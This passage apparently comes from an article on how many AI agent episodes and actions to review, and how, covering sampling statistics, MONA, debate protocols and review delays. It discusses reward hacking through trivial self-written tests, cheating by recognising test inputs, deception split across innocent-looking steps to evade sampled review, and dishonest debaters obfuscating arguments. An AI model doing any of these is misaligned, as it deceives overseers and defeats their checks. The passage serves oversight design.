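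In simulations of 10,000 rounds with a penalty of 2 or 50 per observation, this rule never quite beat the best alternative for either penalty, but it was more reliable across the two. Schulze and Evans later proposed an algorithm for the same problem, which Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues describe as needing much more computation. The paper that introduced it tested it only on bandits of up to 40 rounds.

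When an agent works in many steps, some rewards aren't worth observing, however small the penalty for observing them. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning the value of that position can't help a player choose a move. Krueger and colleagues tested this on a long corridor that forks at the end, where only the two final states matter. Methods that estimated the value of each observation separately did best there, because they didn't observe the corridor. On a simple chain they did worse than methods that observed every state equally often, because they made too many observations. With the higher penalty, never observing anything did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues call their results preliminary.

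A company can apply the same idea to its reviews. If every version of the agent has to read the task description and open the same files, a reviewer's time is better spent rating decisions the agent could have made differently.

### Why the rate should stay above zero

The advice to stop observing holds only if nothing changes, but a deployed agent, its tasks and its grader's mistakes all keep changing. A company that stopped reviewing would miss these changes.

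Christiano also argues for continuing to consult the overseer because people need practice, and someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what they are supposed to do. He considers this a very weak requirement because it applies to the person, not to each machine. One person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines and carefully review only a few decisions a day, or even a month. For example, if the company wants each of ten engineers to review at least five tasks a month, together they must review at least 50, or 0.05% of the total.

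The predictor also needs data, but Christiano expects a sophisticated system to learn much of it from other sources. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even without having seen anyone drop a box. A weaker system may have to consult the overseer regularly to predict their judgements at all. Christiano responds to the worry about cost by pointing out that many similar systems can share the data. If ten companies run the same agent on 100,000 tasks a month each and pool 1,000 evaluations, each company has to evaluate only 100 tasks, or 0.1% of its total.

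Pooling ratings across companies reduces the cost of oversight only if the companies agree on what counts as good work. A bank may reject code that a games studio would accept, and a predictor trained on both sets of ratings could be wrong for both companies. Companies may also be unwilling to share reviews that contain their customers' code. Pooled ratings can help train a predictor, but each company still needs some random reviews of its own work to measure the predictor's error.

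### Many quick reviews or a few careful ones

The company also chooses how much to spend on each review. With \$100,000 a month, it can buy 1,000 reviews at \$100 each, 5,000 at \$20, or ten investigations at \$10,000. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that researchers give too little attention to this kind of trade-off and often focus on actions too subtle for people ever to understand. He thinks the more central case is an AI that takes many actions, any of which a person could understand with enough time, but too many for people to spend that long on each. The overseer has to set a budget per action, and that budget determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can find.

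Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of evaluations a budget can buy, from latency, the time each takes to arrive. Random sampling helps when throughput is limited, because the company can evaluate one task in 100 and spend a hundred times the average budget on it, but it doesn't make that evaluation faster. Slow evaluations hold up agents that have to wait for approval of a dangerous action. They also make training less effective, because the agent has already changed by the time the ratings arrive.

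Quick reviews are better for measuring an average if their mistakes are random and cancel out. Suppose engineers score tasks out of 100, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 20. The random error in a score has a standard deviation of 10 points for a \$20 review and 2 points for a \$100 review. A budget of \$10,000 pays for 500 quick reviews, which give a standard error of 1.0, or 100 careful ones, which give 2.0. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, which more careful reviewing doesn't reduce. But if hurried reviewers consistently overlook problems and score three points too high, buying more quick reviews won't correct the error.

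The company can use biased quick reviews as predictors and correct them with careful ones, using the square-root rule to set the fraction it repeats carefully. Suppose it is running test episodes and gives each a \$20 quick review, so that $a$ is \$21. If quick and careful ratings have a correlation of 0.9, repeating 22% of the reviews carefully is best and lowers the total cost from \$101,000 to \$72,000. Quick reviews lower the total cost only if the correlation is above about 0.75. Below that, the company should do only careful reviews.

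For rare failures, the company should compare how many each kind of review is likely to find per dollar. A \$20 review that catches 30% of security holes finds more of them per dollar than a \$100 review that catches 90%. However, that 30% may all be obvious holes, in which case no number of \$20 reviews will find the subtle ones.

A careful review may also cost more than the reviewer's time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who may rely on AI assistance instead of making their own judgement. Its labelling scheme mixes in sentinel tasks, whose correct answers the employer already knows, and pays a bonus for getting them right. The budget has to cover ordinary pay, the bonuses and the preparation of these tasks. If the company adds one sentinel task for every 20 real ones, and each sentinel task costs \$300 in total, a real review effectively costs \$115.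 This lowers the best sampling rate only from 4.8% to 4.5%.

### Label quality in training

Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured the trade-off for training in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained the language model Llama-3 8B on two-choice questions in areas such as science and common sense. A high-quality label was the true answer and cost a notional \$1. A weak label came from a much smaller model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and usually cost 10 cents. The main method trained the larger model on weak labels first and then on high-quality ones. The table shows the best accuracy they found with this method at each budget, compared with 50% for guessing.

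| Labelling budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The best plan was to buy only weak labels when the budget was small, because a few dozen good ones weren't enough to train the model, and only good labels when it was large. For budgets in between, a mixture did better than either kind alone. A budget of \$257 with 90% weak labels buys roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, spending about half the money on each kind. At \$1,025, weak labels still make up 30% of the labels but take only about 4% of the money.

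Putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt also raised accuracy at \$65 from 70% to 75%. At \$257, using the good labels on the questions where the model's predictions were least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. This second method requires developers to pause training while someone labels the chosen questions, which could take weeks if each label takes an hour of review.

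Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, the best way to train powerful models may be to buy far fewer and much more expensive labels than developers do now. Mallen and Belrose found weak evidence for this. On the MMLU exam, 256 or even 1,024 good labels didn't reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service allowed. It may already have been trained on similar questions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

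These experiments probably resemble training a grader more than training an agent. The models already knew many of the answers, and a few labels were enough to show them what the developers wanted. An agent that has to discover new ways of working may need many more labels. The best accuracy was below 90% in most of the tests, so the experiments don't show which labels are best for a grader that must be right 99% of the time. A small model's mistakes may also differ from those of an engineer in a hurry.

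*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines the related problem of dividing a fixed labelling budget between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning. Many different splits came within 2–10% of the best result, and the range of good splits widened as models grew. This held even when the two kinds of label had different prices, and splits that worked on small models also worked on large ones. Nobody has yet shown that the choice between quick and careful reviews behaves the same way for long agent tasks, but if it does, the company could compare a few mixtures on a small model and use a reasonable one without searching for the exact optimum.

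## Long and expensive episodes

So far, each episode in the running example has been about an hour's work. Some agents now work for days on a single task, and an overseer who reviews 1% of such episodes gets very few ratings. Keeping the old precision would cost the company a hundred times as much, unless it can judge a long episode without reviewing all of it.

### The same work in fewer episodes

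Suppose the agent does the same 100,000 hours of work in 1,000 episodes of 100 hours each. If the cost of a review is proportional to the episode's length, one review costs \$10,000. As before, 90% of the results are acceptable.

| | 100,000 episodes of 1 hour | 1,000 episodes of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running all episodes | \$100,000 | \$100,000 |
| Cost of one review | \$100 | \$10,000 |
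| Reviews at $p$ = 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Cost of the reviews | \$100,000 | \$100,000 |
| Standard error of the acceptance rate | 0.0095 | 0.095 |
| Failure rate that a clean sample rules out | above 0.3% | above 26% |
| Cost of a standard error of 0.0095 | \$100,000 | \$10,000,000 |

The company reviews the same share of the work for the same price, but it learns very little from ten ratings. If nine of the ten results pass, the Wilson interval for the acceptance rate is 60% to 98%. If the company splits the reviews evenly between two versions of the agent, the standard error of the difference is 19 percentage points. In more than a third of months, the engineers will see no unacceptable results, even though about 100 of the 1,000 episodes ended in one.

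Getting back to a standard error of 0.0095 requires reviewing all 1,000 episodes. A standard error of 0.03 requires 100 reviews and costs \$1 million. Following the rule for uneven sampling, by sampling expensive episodes less often, doesn't help here because all the episodes are equally long.

The cost of a review doesn't always grow with the length of the work. An agent might spend four days looking for a faster algorithm, and an engineer could test the result in minutes. At \$2,000 per review, the same budget buys 50 reviews and the standard error falls to 0.042. But an engineer who looks only at the result may miss something the agent did along the way, such as copying customer data to an outside server.

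The problem is worse for training. An improvement that takes 10,000 evaluations would cost \$100 million in reviews, even if one rating of 100 hours' work taught the agent as much as one rating of an hour's work.

### What evaluators do now

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, avoids most of the reviewing by using tasks that software can score, but it still doesn't have enough long tasks. METR estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, and agents usually finish several times faster. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people an estimated eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31.

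METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate, an improvement on the 4.4 times from the previous task collection, which had 14 long tasks. These figures predate a correction METR made to its analysis in March. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

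Software can't score open-ended research, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relied on expert graders. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days, \$3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for experiments per question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, and gave them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because in-depth grading takes experts days.

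Two failures in two attempts rule out only success rates above 78%. The reviews and logs were much more informative than the scores. They showed, for example, that the agents did all the engineering without help but dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments. Another model, working on one of the two questions, had similar problems. An overseer who can run only a few long evaluations should probably use them to learn how the agent fails rather than how often.

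The costs of running and reviewing an episode are also much closer in this study than in the running example. Each agent used roughly \$1,100 of its model budget, and a two-day expert review at \$100 an hour would cost \$1,600. With these costs and a grader whose correlation with the expert is 0.9, the square-root rule gives a review rate of about 40%, compared with 4.8% in the running example. A company that runs such episodes only for testing should therefore run few of them and review a large share.

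AI reviewers are far cheaper. The strongest one in the study cost \$60 per review, but its accuracy is unknown. The agents' own reviewing software, which was given only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers the experts rejected outright. A different tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell how well any of these tools judge quality, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejects everything would have appeared just as accurate.

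The company would have the same difficulty with its ten reviews. A grader with a correlation of 0.9 would cut the standard error from 0.095 to 0.042. But if all ten results are passes, the company can't calculate a correlation. Even with a mixture of results, an estimated correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.24, so the company could hardly tell whether the grader was useful.

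### Rating actions instead of whole episodes

An engineer who spends 100 hours on one episode can rate its individual actions as well as the whole episode. If each episode consists of 100 actions, each about an hour's work, the engineers can rate all 1,000 actions in ten reviewed episodes.

These ratings aren't independent. If the agent misunderstood the task at the start, many of its later actions will be bad for the same reason. Let $m$ be the number of ratings per episode, $\sigma^2$ their variance and $r$ the correlation between two ratings from the same episode. The variance of their average contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $r\sigma^2$, so it equals

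$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\,r\bigr].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. With 100 actions per episode and a correlation of 0.05, it is 5.95, and the 1,000 ratings are worth about 168 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.01 they are worth about 500, and at 0.2 only 48.

The design effect also explains why METR can't make up for its shortage of long tasks by repeating them. It runs every task six times. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the same pattern held for the 31 long tasks, with the model succeeding half the time on the mixed ones. Two runs of the same task would then have a correlation of about 0.67, and the 186 runs would be worth about 43 independent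 ones.

The company can reduce the design effect by rating a few actions from each of many episodes. If it rated one action from every episode, the 1,000 ratings would be independent. However, an engineer can't judge the sixtieth hour of a project without knowing something about the first 59. Let $c_1$ be the cost of learning enough about an episode to judge any of its actions, and $c_2$ the cost of then judging one action. For a fixed budget, the best number of actions per episode is

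$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}.$$

With $c_1=\$500$, $c_2=\$100$ and $r=0.05$, this is about ten. The table shows what \$100,000 buys if 90% of actions are good.

| Actions rated per episode | Episodes | Ratings | Equivalent independent ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 | 167 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 67 | 667 | 460 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 952 | 160 | 0.024 |

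Rating ten actions per episode is nearly three times as efficient as either extreme. But these standard errors are for the share of good actions, and the company usually wants to know the share of good results.

When a single mistake can ruin an episode, the difference is large. Suppose each action has a small, independent chance of being fatal to the whole project, and 10% of episodes fail for this reason. That chance is then about one in 1,000. If the company rates one random action from each of the 1,000 episodes, it will see one fatal action on average, and about a third of the time it will see none. If it uses these 1,000 ratings to estimate the share of episodes that succeed, the standard error is about 0.092, hardly better than the 0.095 from reviewing ten whole episodes.

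Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give a condition under which spot checks are enough. They model a task as a calculation that repeatedly consults an outside source, such as a person's judgement. The calculation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. To pass off a false result, an AI must therefore have used wrong answers for more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, 59 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer. The number of checks needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the length of the calculation.

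If the result depends on every answer being right, the overseer may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Their method also requires the AI to commit to its answers before it knows which ones the overseer will check, and to prove that it carried out the rest of the calculation correctly. Such proofs need precise definitions of every step except the judgements. An agent's work on a real project usually lacks such definitions.

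Some failures aren't visible in any single action. An expert in Kirgis and colleagues' study observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded them one by one. Each decision to drop an idea after a negative test may have looked reasonable, but together these decisions led to a paper with nothing new in it.

Deliberate deception can also take several steps. If a harmful plan consists of two actions that look innocent separately, the company has to review both to notice it. Sampling each action independently at 1% gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance of reviewing both, while sampling whole episodes at 1% gives it a 1 in 100 chance.

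### Training on approval of single actions

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that happens afterwards. At step $i$, in state $s_i$, it looks for the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent trained this way may learn to take actions now that make it easier to get a high reward later, including by tampering with the evaluation.

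Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each action only on its own reward plus an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent now maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from an overseer who expects each step to help.

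This method suits sparse evaluation, although Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind didn't design it to save on reviews. Each rated action has its own training signal, so the developers don't have to spread one final mark over 100 actions. For \$100,000, the company could get several hundred such signals instead of ten, and it could start training on them before the episode ends.

The method deals with what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated rater checked whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests.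 For a problem about counting items in a list, for example, it might test only the empty list and then write code that always returns zero. With MONA, the model got a lower score on its own tests but did much better on thorough tests that it never saw.

In an interview with AXRP podcast host Filan, David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, argues that single steps are easier to oversee because an agent has many more ways to trick people in ten steps than in one. Filan asks why the agent wouldn't write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner replies that the rater, also a language model, probably preferred more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't run the experiment with a rater that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the rater's preference realistic because a human would also find trivial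 tests odd, but this means the method's success depends on the overseer at least slightly preferring the honest action.

To use this method, the company would have to hide the outcome from its reviewers. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can return when approval depends on what happened later. An engineer who rates the twentieth action should therefore see the record only up to that point. This rules out the easiest way to judge an action, looking at how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that difficult approvals might need prediction markets or whole research projects. They also found that the method can work with fairly noisy approval.

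MONA also makes the agent less capable, because the agent won't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand, such as the famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, where the danger from incomprehensible plans is limited. Their tests with language models had only two steps per episode, and they studied longer sequences only in a small grid world. MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within one step, for instance by writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer.

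### Judging an episode before it ends

An engineer can sometimes tell early that a project is going wrong. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded all six of its approaches within the first 14 hours and never found a new one, although it had about 110 hours left. An expert who checked after the first day might well have predicted that both projects would be rejected. But the turning point is easy to find once you know the outcome, and two failed projects can't show how often a successful one looks just as bad after a day.

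A checkpoint review can be used to predict an episode's final rating, with full reviews of a random subset to correct the predictions. Suppose a review after the first ten hours costs \$1,000 and completing the review costs another \$10,000. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.9, the best use of \$100,000 is about 40 checkpoint reviews and six full ones, which gives a standard error of 0.068. If the correlation is 0.7, the best split is 24 and eight, and the standard error is 0.089, only slightly lower than with ten full reviews alone.

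Checkpoints are more useful for stopping runs that look hopeless, especially if each run costs thousands of dollars. The company then never learns how the stopped runs would have ended, so its average covers only the promising ones. It can avoid this by letting a random tenth of the runs it would have stopped continue to the end, and giving each of them a weight of ten in the average.

The company must also decide whether to tell the agent what the reviewer thought. Feedback may improve the agent's work, but the reviewed episodes then differ from the others, so their average no longer measures the agent's unassisted performance. The feedback may also not help much. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design of the studies, Kirgis and colleagues' agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

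### Asking a rival AI to find the mistake

Checking one specific accusation may take much less time than reading 100 hours of work. In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human decides which is right. Each system has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the human can concentrate on the disputed part.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) worked out how little human judgement this might need. In their simplest version, one system writes down every step of its work, an opponent names one step as wrong, and the human checks only that step. An honest opponent can point to a mistake if the work contains one, and a false accusation fails when the human checks it.

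They prove that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is. The honest system also needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the running example, if settling a dispute takes an engineer an hour, the company can judge all 1,000 long episodes for \$100,000, and its standard error returns to 0.0095. The rival system and the written record cost extra. If they triple the cost of running an episode, they add \$200,000 in total, still far less than the \$10 million cost of reviewing everything.

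Human judgement is rarely a clear yes or no, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also study a version in which people may give different answers. In their example, a system surveys research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If its opponent objects, the overseer asks human raters, and the system wins if about three-quarters of them find such a flaw.

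Small errors in such predictions can add up over many steps. Suppose that shifting every judgement by one percentage point changes the probability of the final result by at most about $K$ points. The number of human judgements then grows as $K^2$. For a task with $T$ steps, this saves judgements only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt T$. The constants are also large, so even with $K=1$ the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Researchers seldom try to make such constants small, and a later computer-checked proof uses different ones, but the theorem doesn't show that a few raters would be enough.

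A more recent paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation made up of $s$ simple logical operations, one debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other names a wrong one. The judge reads its location, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and three more bits for the claimed result and its two inputs. That is about 23 bits for a million operations, and doubling the length of the calculation adds only one. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who can check any operation with certainty. A human judge may need an hour to verify a single bit about an agent's work, such as whether a design decision was sensible.

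Both results rely on assumptions about the debaters. Chen and colleagues object that in practice the two systems may differ in ability, and both may lack a good enough reason to be truthful. In doubly-efficient debate, both systems must also be able to predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens if the human is consistently wrong about some kinds of question. A dishonest debater could then try to steer the dispute towards those questions.

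The company can guard against these problems by treating the result of a debate as a prediction and reviewing a few randomly chosen episodes in full. Ten full reviews would reveal only frequent errors, though. They would have an 89% chance of exposing at least one wrong verdict if debates erred on 20% of episodes, but a 40% chance if debates erred on 5%.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

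The written record is also a burden, because a system documenting a piece of software would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate avoids this by letting the systems fill in details only where they disagree. Suppose a rival claims that a function gives the wrong result. The first system traces the calculation, and the rival disputes one call to a software library. They continue until they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses, which an engineer can check in a minute.

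Recursive debate has a serious weakness that Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest system can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its honest opponent can't find the false one. Both may know that the argument contains a flaw, but the dishonest side wins if the opponent has to name it. This problem came up in experiments with debates.

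*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can locate it, the estimator can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and the prover can't show which of them is too low.

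The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. However, an honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper had a definition of stability that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and are now coauthors.

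Stability is hard to achieve in long projects. Suppose a result is right only if 100 independent steps all worked. If each step has a 99.9% chance of having worked, the result has about a 90% chance of being right. If the estimator puts each step's chance at 99% instead, the figure drops to about 37%, so a change of less than one percentage point per step turns a convincing argument into a losing one. The agent can make its argument more stable by adding tests that each cover many steps, but that takes extra work. When no stable argument exists, the method rejects work that may be good, which makes the company safer but leads it to underestimate its agent.

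Most experiments on debate so far have used language models as both debaters and judges, on standard sets of questions. These experiments have produced some encouraging results, but they don't show how much expert time a debate about several days of an agent's work would save.

### Borrowing evaluations from similar agents

If ten reviews are too few, the company can also use what it knows about earlier versions of the agent, or about similar agents elsewhere. Suppose the average acceptance rate of such agents is 90%, and individual agents typically differ from this average by $\tau$. The company can combine the average with its own ten reviews, which have a variance of $v=0.009$. The best estimate gives its own reviews a weight of

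$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v}$$

and the group average the rest. If agents differ by five points, the standard error falls from 0.095 to 0.044. If they differ by ten, it falls to 0.069.

Pooling makes the estimate slow to respond to a real change. With $\tau$ at five points, the company's own reviews get a weight of only 22%. If a new version is much worse than its predecessors, doing acceptable work only 70% of the time, the combined estimate will still average about 86%. Pooling works worst when the agent has changed the most, which is also when the company most needs to know about the change.

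Evaluators can also pool results across tasks. METR fits a single curve to a model's results on tasks of every length, so success on one-hour tasks contributes to the estimate for eight-hour ones. For tasks longer than any in the collection, the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

Similar-looking tasks can also require different abilities. In an earlier experiment by Kirgis's group, an agent using an older Claude model and much the same software built and released an iPhone app by itself. Anyone who had pooled that success with the research projects would have overestimated how well an agent would do on them. With so few long evaluations, the company will also struggle to find out whether two kinds of task are similar enough to pool.

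### Ratings that arrive too late

A 100-hour episode takes just over four days to run. At \$100 an hour, a \$10,000 review takes one engineer 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, so the company gets its rating about three weeks after the agent started. Splitting the review among five engineers would shorten the wait, but each would have to learn about the project.

If a rating takes three weeks to arrive and the developers update the agent every week, the rating describes a version that is three updates old. Weighting old reviews to represent the new version doesn't help, because with episodes of 100 actions, even a modest change in the agent can make ten old reviews less informative than one review of the new version.

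The delay also lets failures accumulate. At a 1% review rate, any new mistake happens about 100 times before the company selects an episode containing it. If the mistake ruins one long episode in ten, nearly 60 more projects will fail during the two-and-a-half-week review.

Delays remain even when scoring is automatic. METR could in theory finish the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations in about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because runs have to be restarted and several people check the ones that look like cheating. Its tracking page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

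The company can keep an older version in service until the newer one's ratings arrive, giving up some improvement to use a version whose performance it knows. It can also have engineers rate sampled actions while the episode is still running. They could then report a bad decision within a day or so and stop the agent from repeating it for three weeks. Developers will still have to wait the full three weeks to learn of a failure that appears only in the finished work.
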